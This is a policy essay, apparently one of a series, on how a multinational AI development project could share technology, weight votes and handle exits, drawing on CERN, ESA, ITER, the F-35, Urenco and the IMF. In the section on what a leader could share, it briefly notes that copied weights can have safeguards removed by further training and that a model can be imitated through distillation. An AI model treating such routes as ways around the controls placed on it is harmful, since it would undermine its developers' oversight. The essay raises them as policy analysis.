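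## What lagging members would gain and what technology would leak

A lagging state would join a shared AI project largely to learn how to build advanced AI, since it could use that knowledge even if the project collapsed. The leader would be most reluctant to share this knowledge, because a member that has learned enough can leave and compete.

Suppose two bakers, Anna and Ben, earn 60,000 and 30,000 euros a year, and Anna earns more because of her recipes. If they merged, their shop would earn 100,000. But after a year Ben could leave with the recipes and earn 45,000 on his own, while Anna would earn only 50,000 because she would face a better competitor. Ben could therefore demand at least 45,000 to stay, which would leave Anna at most 55,000, less than she earned alone. She might still agree to merge if Ben paid for his lessons by taking only 25,000 in the first year. Both would then earn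 more over two years than if they had stayed apart.

A lagging state could also contribute money, talent or chips in exchange for what it learns. Joint projects in science, space and defence have required very different contributions for this.

### Paying by income and publishing everything

The convention that founded CERN avoids the problem of leaking technology by ruling out military work and requiring the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available, so even countries that pay nothing can read them. Members pay for the use of the machines, a say in running the laboratory and a chance for their companies to win contracts.

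CERN says its 25 member states owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026. Germany pays 20.4 percent of this and Estonia 0.2 percent, because contributions follow national income. India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed rivals, both contribute as associate members. This would be much harder to arrange if CERN's results had military value.

CERN tries to give each member a fair return, a share of contracts that matches its share of the budget, but often falls short. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists 18 of the 25 members as "poorly balanced" on supply contracts for the year from March 2026. These 18, which include Germany and the United Kingdom, pay almost two thirds of the budget. The two host countries, France and Switzerland, are well balanced.

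Bastianin and Del Bo (2019) found in *Procurement in Big Science Centres* that companies' technology strongly influenced which won CERN contracts, but that the fair-return rules and a home bias also mattered. Companies that win contracts seem to learn from them. Florio, Giffoni and colleagues (2018) surveyed 669 suppliers for *Big science, learning, and innovation* and found that those that worked closely with CERN performed better as a result. This finding relies on the suppliers' own answers, which may overstate CERN's contribution.

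### Contracts in proportion to payments

The European Space Agency (ESA) applies fair return much more strictly. Under its rule of "geographical return", companies in each member state receive contracts roughly in proportion to what their government pays. A country with a weak space industry can therefore pay for its companies to gain experience from contracts they would not win in open competition. ESA also wants companies to benefit from what it learns. Its intellectual property rules describe its information as a pool of knowledge that can make European industry more competitive (ESA 2023).

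The best figures on what a member gains come from the United Kingdom. The UK Space Agency estimates that every £1 paid to ESA brought a direct return of £7.49, and that output per worker rose by 3.9 percent at companies with ESA contracts. It also estimates a total economic impact of £7.0 billion against costs of £2.4 billion, or about £2.90 per pound of cost. Even the lower figure would make membership a good investment, though a country might also have gained by spending the money directly on its space companies.

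ESA's geo-return rule makes it harder to choose the best supplier. SatNews (2024) reported that it has frequently forced lead contractors to pick subcontractors from a particular country, and that people often blame it for manufacturing delays. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for abolishing it in a report on European competitiveness, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*. There appears to be no audited figure for what the rule costs.

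ESA's members have kept the geo-return policy anyway. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reported that ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, called it "a very fundamental rule" that member states strongly supported. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* explains that simpler purchasing could hurt "emerging" members, which is partly why reform has been cautious. Under ESA's newer Fair Return scheme, the company that wins a contract chooses how to spend its value. ESA will try this on launch contracts before extending it to satellites, according to Advanced Television's *ESA introduces Fair Return structure*.

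A shared AI project could spread some work in this way, such as collecting data or building data centres. But this would be a poor way to choose the team that trains the main model, because a delay of a few months could use up most of the lead.

### Contributions in kind

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has the most generous sharing rule of these projects. The European Union pays 45.6 percent of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States pay 9.1 percent each, according to ITER. A presentation at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026) confirmed that all seven members nonetheless share all the intellectual property. *Article 10 Information and Intellectual Property* of ITER's founding agreement requires equal treatment of members.

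Members also learn by building. About nine tenths of their contributions are finished components, systems or buildings rather than cash, so each country's companies must work out how to make difficult parts, which teaches them more than reading another member's drawings would.

The cost of this arrangement is hard to measure, because each member pays for its own parts at its own prices. A European Commission working paper put the total in the 2001 plan at €5.9 billion, in 2008 prices. Members had to deliver the agreed components whatever they cost. The 2010 plan implied roughly €13 billion, according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*, and ITER officials have said they cannot give a precise figure. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, notes that the schedule has slipped several times. Contributions in kind can't explain all of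 the added cost and delay, since nobody has built such a machine before.

The United States, China and Russia can share ITER's technology because none of them expects to gain much from it soon. The reactor is an experiment and will not generate electricity. If one member were a few months from a working power plant, it would probably want to renegotiate.

### Tiers of access and closed source code

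The F-35 fighter programme, Belfield's model for an AI alliance, sells access in tiers and keeps the most valuable technology from every partner. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) that eight countries had promised about $4.5 billion, or 14 percent of the development cost. The United Kingdom paid $2.06 billion for the top tier, which brought ten posts in the programme office and a say in what the aircraft should do. Canada paid $100 million for the bottom tier, which brought one post and no direct vote on requirements.

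Partners learned a good deal for this money. Whatever a partner's tier, its staff in the programme office could read most of the unclassified documents, which covered design, manufacturing and logistics. Companies from partner countries also did some of the work. BAE Systems joined Lockheed Martin's team, Rolls-Royce worked on engines, and the Dutch company Fokker developed composite doors.

Hunt's *Access denied?* (2025) reports that even the United Kingdom and Italy lack full access to the F-35's core technologies and source code, and that this has fed rumours of an American "kill switch". POGO's *The F-35 and the Captured State* reports that the US government's access is limited too, because Lockheed Martin owns the design details and software code.

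The programme made companies compete for contracts instead of guaranteeing each country a share. GAO explains that guaranteed shares had raised costs and caused delays in earlier programmes, including a joint air-defence system. They had also raised the cost of building the F-16 fighter with European partners, although GAO's 1990 report on the F-16 called the extra costs "reasonably competitive".

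Keeping secrets from partners also caused delays. American companies needed more than 400 export authorisations in the early phase of the Joint Strike Fighter programme and expected to need over 1,000 in the next. One partner complained that some American firms avoided its companies because of the paperwork. Three years later, GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) still forecast far more authorisations than in past programmes.

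The United States also paid for the overruns on the project it controlled. The expected cost of the development phase rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion between 1996 and 2003, and the partners did not have to cover any of the increase. Because they had no control over the design, they had a good argument for not paying when the Americans changed it. A leader that kept control of a joint AI project should expect to bear most of its overruns as well.

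### How centrifuge designs reached Pakistan

Uranium enrichment is a closer parallel to AI, because the same machine serves civilian and military purposes. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need. In 1970 the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in the Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together, and a year later they founded the company Urenco.

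In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Laufer (2005) describes what followed in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*. Within a week, Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo without clearance but with his employers' consent. In late 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, his employers asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges. He had unsupervised access to the documents for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers.

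The German designs leaked through the Netherlands. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a file in the British national archives, explains that all three governments should have approved any foreigner's access. A Dutch security officer cleared Khan for secret work without telling the joint body responsible, and later had to retire. Khan also took documents home, where he and his wife translated them. A careless contractor in any of the three countries could therefore expose another member's secrets.

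The partners could not undo the leak or even quickly establish what had been taken. A Dutch government report in 1980 left open whether Khan had obtained anything, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. Pakistan had already enriched its first uranium in April 1978. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge parts to Iran and Libya. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence, but he won an appeal two years later because he had not received a proper summons.

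Laufer considers the list of suppliers even more important than the designs, because Pakistan could not make many of the parts itself. A thief who copied an AI model's weights would similarly depend on others for chips. But a thief who had enough chips could use the model almost at once, whereas Pakistan needed more than two years after Khan came home to enrich any uranium.

### Centrifuges in a black box

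Urenco later supplied its centrifuges to the United States without revealing how they worked. According to a Dutch parliament document from 1992–93, the plan was for Urenco to make the machines in Europe and for its technicians to supervise them in the American plant. The plant opened in New Mexico in 2010.

Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, call such plants "black boxes" because the company that runs one has no access to the technology inside. A separate company, ETC, holds the designs. Urenco and a French firm own ETC, but the UK Foreign Office's *Cardiff Agreement* (2005) bars both from ETC's classified information. It also requires all four governments to agree before any centrifuge technology leaves their territory.

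American regulators needed some of Urenco's secrets to check that the plant was safe and license it, so a 1990 agreement (UK Foreign Office, 1990) allowed Urenco to share them. Hibbs and Rengifo add that a few people at Urenco's American subsidiary also received design information. A sealed AI model would need similar exceptions to secrecy, because inspectors who could only ask it questions might miss dangerous behaviour.

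The United States meets about a third of its demand for enriched uranium this way, from a single plant, according to Power Magazine. But it has no other commercial enrichment plant, and World Nuclear News' *US enrichment companies end 2025 on high note* describes the country as dependent on foreign companies. The American firm Centrus is expanding production with its own centrifuge.

Washington also accepted limits on its use of the uranium, which the 1992 agreement allows only for "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". Garvey (2012), in *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, examined whether the uranium could fuel reactors that make tritium, a gas used in American warheads. One reading of the text would permit this, but the Department of Energy has consistently insisted on American uranium and technology for this purpose.

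The United Kingdom has more freedom because it co-owns the technology. In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help make fuel for military reactors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains that the treaties allow Britain, as a nuclear-weapon state, to use the centrifuges in a separate military plant. Britain's partners could block the supply of centrifuges by voting against it in ETC, but the Dutch government has indicated its approval. Co-ownership has therefore given Britain a military option that the United States did not get as a customer.

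### What a leader in AI could share

A joint AI project could share four things with its members, and each gives them more independence than the one before:

| What the project shares | What a member gains | What could leak | Whether the leader can stop sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, such as the design of a new drug | The result itself | Very little about the AI | Yes, for later results |
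| Use of a model on the project's computers | Work by the newest AI | Answers that help train a rival model | Yes, at once |
| Model weights | A copy to run and change | The whole model | No, once a member has a copy |
| Training know-how | The ability to build new models | Methods that also improve future models | No |

Outputs are the safest thing to share, and the leader can hold back any that have military value. They resemble CERN's published results, and they would suit a state that mainly wants better medicine. But a member that receives only outputs depends on the project to choose which problems to work on.

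Letting a member use the model is like the arrangement at the Urenco plant in New Mexico, because the member gets the output without the technology. The leader can watch for misuse or cut off access. The model could even run on sealed computers in the member's own country. This would be riskier than hosting a sealed centrifuge, because someone who broke in could copy the weights perfectly, while someone who stole a centrifuge would still have to learn how to manufacture it.

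A member can also learn from a model by collecting millions of its answers and training another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The leader can make this harder by limiting how many questions each member asks. Models that are good at AI research pose a greater danger because, unlike centrifuges, they could help a member design their successors. The leader would have to block that use, and members that had joined to catch up would notice that they were being denied this help.

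A leader that shares a model's weights permanently gives up control of the model. A member could remove its safeguards with further training, run as many copies as its chips allowed, or let a spy steal the weights. The leader loses less by sharing an older model. Weights that were six months old would usually add little to what a member could already download for free, since the best open models trail the leading ones by only about four months. A leader could therefore share old weights with little loss, except those of models with unusually dangerous abilities. Forethought's plan to split the weights among founders would prevent any single government from holding the full weights of a new model.

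A lagging state would most want training know-how, because a copied model falls behind within months, while a team that knows how to train one can build the next. The leader also can't limit how members use this knowledge, since nobody can inspect what a researcher remembers. Intelsat could restrict the use of joint inventions to its own satellites because outsiders can inspect a satellite. The leader has more reason to share safety know-how than any other kind, because an accident in another country could harm it too.

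The risk of sharing knowledge with a member also depends on how many chips it has. China has the world's second-largest stock of AI compute and could use it to apply new training methods. A small ally with few chips could not build a competitive model even if it knew all the project's methods, so the main danger is that the knowledge would pass through it to someone else, as Urenco's designs passed through the Netherlands.

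### Whether a joint project could keep secrets

Critics object that a project with many governments could not keep secrets, and that this alone might make it a bad idea for the leading state. Adding members would raise the risk of a leak. If each of the nine founders in Forethought's plan had a 2 percent chance each year of leaking the project's main secrets, the chance of at least one leak over five years would be about 60 percent, compared with about 10 percent for one country on its own.

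Supporters reply that companies already leak secrets, through staff who change employers and through spying that RAND doubts they can stop alone. As an invented example, if four American companies each had an independent 5 percent chance a year of losing their secrets, the chance of at least one loss over five years would be about 64 percent. Whether a joint project would leak more than the companies do now therefore depends on what it replaces, and one that replaced them with a few well-guarded sites might not.

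The reply fails if the United States could instead build a national project with the same safeguards, because foreign members would then only add risk. It also fails if the companies keep working outside the joint project, since their leaks would add to the project's own.

Limiting membership would help prevent leaks, and so would dividing the work so that few people in any country knew the whole method. Urenco's governments tightened their rules after Khan's theft. Hibbs and Rengifo report that the governments have shared a system for protecting data since at least the mid-1990s, backed by their counterintelligence agencies. The Cardiff Agreement also obliges each country to tell the others promptly about any suspected leak. The Netherlands became especially cautious and debated that agreement for two years before ratifying it. But a prompt warning would be less useful in AI, because a thief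 could start using a stolen model before the partners had finished investigating.

Supporters add that membership removes a reason to spy or to build a rival, since members get the technology anyway. This is true only for the technology the project shares. A member that could only use the model would still want the know-how, and would now have officials close to it. Membership would also do nothing to stop spying by non-members, such as Pakistan in Khan's case.

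Lagging members would welcome some leakage, because it would stop one government from having the most powerful AI to itself. The leading state would see that leakage as a loss, unless it also worried about its own government having that much power.

Middle powers would be easier to satisfy than China. Reliable use of the best model, along with some safety know-how and older weights, would be a real improvement for most of them and would pose little risk to the United States. China can build models that are only months behind, so it would gain little from these. It would want current weights or training know-how, which the United States could not take back if the project failed.

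## Whether votes weighted by contribution can satisfy both sides

A member that can't take the technology home might still join if given enough say over how the project uses it. Many international organisations that handle large sums give more votes to members that pay more. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, has done so since the 1940s. Both the United States and China belong to it, and its members have argued for twenty years over how much of the vote China should have.

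### How the IMF divides votes

Each member of the IMF pays in a sum called its quota. The IMF also uses the quota to decide how many votes a member has, how much it can borrow and how much it receives when the organisation issues new reserves. A member can normally borrow up to 145 percent of its quota in a year and 435 percent in total.

Every IMF member gets the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for each 100,000 SDR of its quota. (The SDR is the IMF's unit of account, worth about $1.34.) Ethiopia has a quota of 300.7 million SDR and 4,459 votes (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*). Its quota accounts for 3,007 of these, and the other 1,452, about a third, are basic votes. The same 1,452 votes add almost nothing to the roughly 830,000 that the United States gets from its quota.

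IMF members fixed basic votes at 5.502 percent of the total (IMF quota table, 2010) so that small countries' share of the vote does not shrink as quotas grow. This is why the United States has 17.42 percent of the quotas but 16.49 percent of the votes.

A formula guides the size of quotas. The IMF gives its four parts these weights:

| Part of the formula | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
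| GDP | 50% | Size of the economy, with 60% of the weight on market exchange rates and 40% on purchasing power |
| Openness | 30% | Trade and other current payments to and from abroad |
| Variability | 15% | How much foreign income and capital flows fluctuate |
| Reserves | 5% | Foreign currency and similar assets |

The IMF then raises each country's result to the power 0.95, which narrows the gaps slightly in favour of small economies. A country that scored 200 times as much as another before this step would score about 153 times as much after it.

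The IMF's quota formula doesn't determine quotas by itself, because members negotiate the actual numbers. Changing quotas requires 85 percent of the votes and the consent of any member whose quota would change. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, which is enough to block a change because the other members together have only 83.51 percent.

Large developing countries can block changes too if they act together. The five original members of the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) have about 14 percent of the votes, just short of the 15 percent they would need. The later members (Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates) bring the total to nearly 17 percent. But these countries want to change the quotas, which requires American votes.

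### Reforms that wait for Congress

In 2006, IMF members agreed to raise the quotas of China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey, the four countries furthest below their proper share. The IMF planned to follow this with a new quota formula, a second round of increases and additional basic votes to protect poor countries.

In December 2010, the member governments agreed to a larger reform that would double total quotas and shift shares towards fast-growing economies. China's share would rise from about 4 percent to 6.4 percent, and the United States would keep its veto. The reform needed approval from the US Congress, which did not approve it until December 2015, so it took effect only in January 2016. Members had meant to complete the next review by January 2014, but they finished it in 2020 without agreeing on any increase.

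The IMF's 16th quota review, in December 2023, kept each country's share the same. It would raise every quota by 50 percent, bringing the total from about 476 billion SDR to 716 billion, or $960 billion. Tran notes in *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform* that governments postponed the harder question of how to redistribute quotas and asked for a new formula by June 2025.

Even this increase needs consent from members with 85 percent of the quotas. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) lists 132 members, including China, Russia and Iran, that had consented by late October 2025. Those 132 members held 72.78 percent of the quotas. The United States had not consented, and without it the total could reach only about 82.6 percent.

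The IMF's executive board has repeatedly extended the deadline, most recently in May 2026, when it moved the date to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). In October, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the administration was still seeking approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). The IMF still listed the old American quota that month.

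Developing countries want to move on to the question of shares. Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026) reported in September that BRICS finance ministers and central bankers had asked for a stronger voice. In October, China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, called for a new formula, a clear timetable and a meaningful shift in shares, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*.

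Bessent accepted that any future change in shares should reflect each country's position in the world economy and follow a new formula. This sounds close to China's stance, but it leaves open how to measure a country's economic position, and the choice of measure determines who gains.

The 16th review would leave the American share and veto almost unchanged, yet Congress has held it up for nearly three years. A joint AI project could not wait that long for money. Forethought proposes that its project sell equity in stages to pay for successive training runs. At the growth rate Abecassis and colleagues use, the leading training run becomes about 80 times as expensive in five years, as long as the 2010 reform waited. The founders would need a way to raise money without a new vote in Congress each time.

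### China's vote and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China has 6.40 percent of IMF quotas and about 6.1 percent of the votes. It produces about 17 percent of the world's output at market exchange rates and nearly 20 percent after adjusting for price differences. Japan's economy is less than a quarter the size of China's at market rates, but its quota is slightly larger, at 6.47 percent.

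The gap would be smaller if members followed their own formula. GDP makes up half of it, and before compression that half alone would give China a share of close to 9 percent. The complaint is also old. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites work from 2003 in which Rapkin and Strand found that China, Japan and South Korea had much less weight in the IMF than their economies justified.

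American officials can reply that the United States is under-represented as well. It produces about 26 percent of the world's output at market exchange rates but has 16.49 percent of the votes. After adjusting for price differences between countries, its share of output is about 15 percent, so by that measure it has slightly too many votes. Each government can therefore choose a reasonable measure that favours it.

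In October 2013, while the 2010 reform was waiting for Congress, Xi Jinping proposed a new lender, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). The United States urged its allies to stay out. The United Kingdom applied anyway in March 2015, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea soon followed. The bank opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members and $100 billion of capital. The United States and Japan did not join.

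China provided about 30 percent of the capital of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and has more than a quarter of the votes. The most important decisions need 75 percent, so China can block them on its own, as the United States can at the IMF. China evidently did not object in principle to weighted votes or to one country having a veto.

China's small vote at the IMF was only one reason for the AIIB's creation. The bank finances roads, power plants and other projects, so it competes more directly with the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank than with the IMF. China also had construction companies that wanted work abroad and large foreign reserves to invest. Congress finally approved the IMF reform a week before the AIIB's founding agreement took effect, but the timing does not prove that the new bank changed anyone's mind.

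China kept its seat at the IMF while it built the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It could not do the same in an AI project that banned frontier training elsewhere, since a rival laboratory would break the rules. A state that expected to be under-represented would have to negotiate an acceptable share of votes before joining, because it could not later improve its position by building an alternative.

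### Why votes are not the same as power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara merge their bakeries, and Anna has 52 votes while Ben and Clara have 24 each. If a simple majority decides, Anna can decide everything alone. If decisions need two thirds of the votes, she needs the support of either Ben or Clara. If they need 85 percent, all three must agree, so Ben can block a decision as easily as Anna can.

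The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, is based on how often each member is crucial to a combination that could pass a proposal, meaning that the proposal would fail without that member. Under the two-thirds rule, three combinations can pass a proposal: Anna and Ben, Anna and Clara, or all three. Anna is crucial in every one, but Ben only in the first and Clara only in the second. Anna therefore has three fifths of the voting power.

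| Votes needed | Anna (52 votes) | Ben (24 votes) | Clara (24 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 85 percent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* also cites research by Leech, who found that the United States has much more power in the IMF than its share of votes suggests, but that this power falls steeply as the required majority rises. A high threshold lets the United States block a decision alone, but it also means the United States needs almost everyone else's consent to pass one. Leech concluded that the 85 percent rule severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions.

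### Who would decide in Forethought's project

The United States would have 52 percent of the equity in Forethought's alliance project, so it could make ordinary decisions alone by simple majority. The two-thirds rule for major decisions protects the allies, but how well it does so depends on a detail that the draft treaty leaves out.

Forethought's draft treaty makes votes proportional to equity but gives companies no votes. It does not specify whether a major decision needs two thirds of all equity or two thirds of the equity that carries votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent on offer to later buyers, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes. The United States, with 52 percent of all equity, would then have 67.5 percent of the votes, just above the two thirds needed under the second reading.

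This would happen only if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points, so a small purchase by a few countries would prevent it. But the same problem could arise on the first day, because the project sells this equity in stages and nobody would own it yet. If unsold equity doesn't count, the United States would begin with 67.5 percent.

It's also unclear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft lists influence over decisions among the benefits that members get and non-members don't, which suggests that non-members' equity carries none. The American share of the votes would then depend on the counting rule as follows:

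| Equity that counts | American share | Can the United States pass major decisions alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All equity, including equity without votes | 52.0% | No |
| Founders, later buyers (all countries) | 57.8% | No |
| Founders, countries in good standing | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 77.6% | Yes |

Under the first rule, the same treaty clause could give an ally either no influence or a veto. An ally could have a veto if major decisions needed two thirds of all equity but only the founders had votes. The United States would then need another 14.7 points, and its eight allies would have 15 between them, so an ally with the average share, just under 2 points, could block any major decision.

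In the main version of the plan, two thirds of the nine founders must also consent, so the United States would need at least five allies however the project weighted votes. Even if the United States could meet the two-thirds weighted vote alone, this requirement would limit it to about 25 percent of the power over major decisions, as measured by the Banzhaf index, and each ally would have about 9 percent.

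The index probably overstates the allies' power because it treats every combination of votes as equally likely. Governments that rely on the United States for their defence would seldom join three others to defeat it in a vote.

The draft treaty does not require the founders' separate consent. Amendments count as major decisions, so under either of the last two counting rules the United States could rewrite the treaty on its own. It could also choose the company that builds the AI and decide when to deploy it. Forethought warns that the plan's details are almost certainly wrong. Adding a requirement for the founders' consent would be easy, and an ally would be unwise to sign the treaty without one.

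### Weighting AI votes by compute, money or population

The founders of an AI project would have to choose what earns a vote. The table compares the shares that different measures would give if every country joined, using Epoch AI's estimates for compute:

| Basis for votes | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Output at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% | 57% |
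| Output adjusted for prices | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% |

#### Compute

The United States would readily accept votes weighted by compute, because it would have enough votes to pass even decisions that needed a two-thirds majority. China would have no reason to accept them, and neither would most middle powers unless they wanted the project's services much more than a say in it.

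A vote for every chip would also encourage members to buy more chips, which is a bad incentive in a project meant to end a race. Members would have to agree on which country gets the vote for each chip. Qatar would gain votes from the data centres that American companies run there if location decided it, while the United States would gain them if ownership did. One advantage of counting chips is that China would have a reason to declare its smuggled ones.

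#### Money

Weighting votes by financial contribution is less neutral than it sounds, because someone must decide who may pay. If members could buy as many votes as they liked, China could try to outbid the United States, so the United States would insist on a limit. The IMF has such a limit, and a country can't raise its own quota by offering to pay more. In practice, governments negotiate their shares first and pay accordingly.

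If votes in an AI project followed national income, as CERN's contributions do, China would have 17 percent and the European Union about as much. Both would find this attractive, but the United States would lose its majority. With 26 percent, it could not block a decision alone under a two-thirds rule.

Weighting votes by money also undervalues members that supply something scarce. If the eight allies in Forethought's plan divided their 15 percent by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 percent and the Netherlands about 1 percent. Forethought would give board seats only to countries that provide more than 1 percent of the investment, so the Netherlands might narrowly miss one, even though it is a founder because of ASML. The draft treaty lets members contribute goods and services instead of cash, which could help the Dutch, but members would have to agree on what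 priority access to ASML's chipmaking machines is worth.

#### Population

Votes based on population would suit many poorer countries and India, which would have slightly more votes than China. The United States would have about one vote in 25 and would refuse.

Poorer countries may accept very few votes if the organisation provides something they need. Ethiopia has 0.09 percent of the votes at the IMF and shares a seat on the 25-member board with 16 other African countries. But Yaregal reports that its current loan programme is worth about $3.4 billion, or 850 percent of its quota. Countries in a similar position might join an AI project for cheap access to good models, whatever the voting formula.

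#### A mixed formula

The founders could combine these measures, as the IMF does. If compute counted for half, and population and output at market rates for a quarter each, the United States would have 43.5 percent of the votes, China 13.5 percent and all other countries together 43 percent.

The effect would depend on the majority required. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States could block any decision alone, but China could not. If a simple majority were enough and the other countries always voted as a bloc, any two of the United States, China and the bloc could outvote the third. China would then have as much power as the United States, with less than a third as many votes. The other countries are unlikely to be so united, but the United States would still need some of their votes to pass anything that China opposed.

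To give China a veto under this formula, the founders would have to require more than 86.5 percent of the votes. It would be simpler to base votes on output at market rates and copy the IMF's 85 percent rule. The United States and China would each have more than 15 percent of the votes, so each would have a veto.

No formula for weighting votes can give both the United States and China what they want on the same decision. Washington would want to be able to go ahead without China's consent, and Beijing would want to prevent that.

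The two governments could still divide the decisions. The United States might control budgets, contractors and engineering, while each government could veto military use and the release of model weights. This would work best for decisions that one side cares about much more than the other. But both would care intensely about what the AI is trained to do and when the project deploys it, so those decisions would be the hardest to divide.

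A veto's value also depends on what happens when a vote fails. When a vote to change IMF quotas fails, the old quotas stay in force, which suits the United States. In an AI project, a veto would protect a worried member if work could not proceed to the next step until enough members approved it, but not if work continued until enough members voted to stop it.

In Forethought's project, deploying models and releasing model weights would require a two-thirds vote. Training would follow a safety policy that also needs a two-thirds vote, but the draft treaty doesn't specify whether training could begin before members had agreed on one. A lagging power would want the project to wait. The leader would be more reluctant, because it could lose its lead during a deadlock if anyone outside the project kept working.

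## Whether exit rights and staged commitments would hold

A member that keeps losing votes can leave, and this right makes joining safer. Suppose Ben the baker earns 30,000 euros a year alone and thinks a merger with Anna is equally likely to bring him 40,000 or 15,000. On average he would earn 27,500, so he refuses. If he could quickly leave a bad merger and go back to earning 30,000, he would average 35,000, so he would join.

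But once Ben had learned Anna's recipes, he could also leave a good merger and compete with her, so the exit right that persuades him to join would give Anna a reason to refuse.

Members of an AI project would be most tempted to leave just before it reached AGI, when they had learned nearly everything and had only the last step to take alone. By Aarne and Petrie's formula in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a member would leave first if that gave it a 74 percent chance of winning the renewed race, again the same threshold. The threshold would fall to 56 percent for a member that valued winning twice as much as cooperating. They think inspections could expose a breach quickly enough to keep the leaver's chances low. But the states in their model build AI separately, whereas a state that left a joint laboratory would take the project's methods with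 it.

### Exit terms for a limit on AI

Finke pointed out in July 2026 that few authors have worked out how an AI agreement should end. Finke imagines that China and NATO members cap the computing power anyone may use for training, then raise the cap in steps. They can't switch off each other's data centres, so they obey mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke uses four criteria to rate several ways of deciding when to raise the cap. A method is accurate if the cap rises only when the danger has fallen, and verifiable if everyone can tell whether the condition holds. It preserves sovereignty if governments stay free to change their minds, and it has precedent if earlier treaties have used it successfully.

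| Condition for raising or ending the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
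| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members settle later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke combines several of these. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions for safe development. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave early on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

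The four-month notice period is based on how long data centres take to build. Finke mainly worries that a state outside the agreement will obtain enough chips to match the members and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke cites a study of 86 agreements, about 70 percent of which have longer notice periods.

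Finke would not include a right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up, because states' use of such rights has caused disputes. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise its departure. Finke prefers the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and bound its members for about 14 years. That treaty is a mixed precedent because several members violated its spirit or terms before Japan gave notice.

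Finke argues that a larger capability gap would let members choose more accurate conditions, even if these were harder to verify, provided that the leader cared most about safety. The gap also means that a notice period protects the leader better than the laggard. If China gave four months' notice, the United States could restart from a position seven months ahead. If the United States gave the same notice, China would have four months to prepare for a race that it would start seven months behind.

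### What changes when states build together

Finke's exit terms would work less well in a joint project than under a cap, where every state keeps its own laboratories and can speed them up again. A laggard that had closed its laboratories to join a project could not rebuild them in four months, so it would need either much longer notice or permission to keep a smaller programme running.

A longer notice period would also give a departing member more time to learn from the project. The project could shut out the member's staff on the day the member gave notice, but a member that expected this would copy what it could first.

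Progress by an outsider would often give members a reason to stay in a joint project, since leaving would divide their resources. Finke cites such progress as the reason to allow withdrawal, so this strengthens the case for a project without exit rights. But governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and Finke warns that they are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little freedom.

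Forethought's draft treaty for an alliance project contains no rule on leaving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, members of such a treaty may normally leave only if all the others consent, if the members meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. This rule would do more to bind a small ally that cared about its legal reputation than a country that could ignore it without much risk.

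Finke discusses building AI jointly mainly as a reason to relax the cap. Once a global project existed, its members could let it exceed the cap while everyone else stayed under it. But governments might never create the project, because it could become powerful compared with any one of them. If the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state could also keep the cap in force by refusing.

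### What past exits cost

#### The United States and ITER

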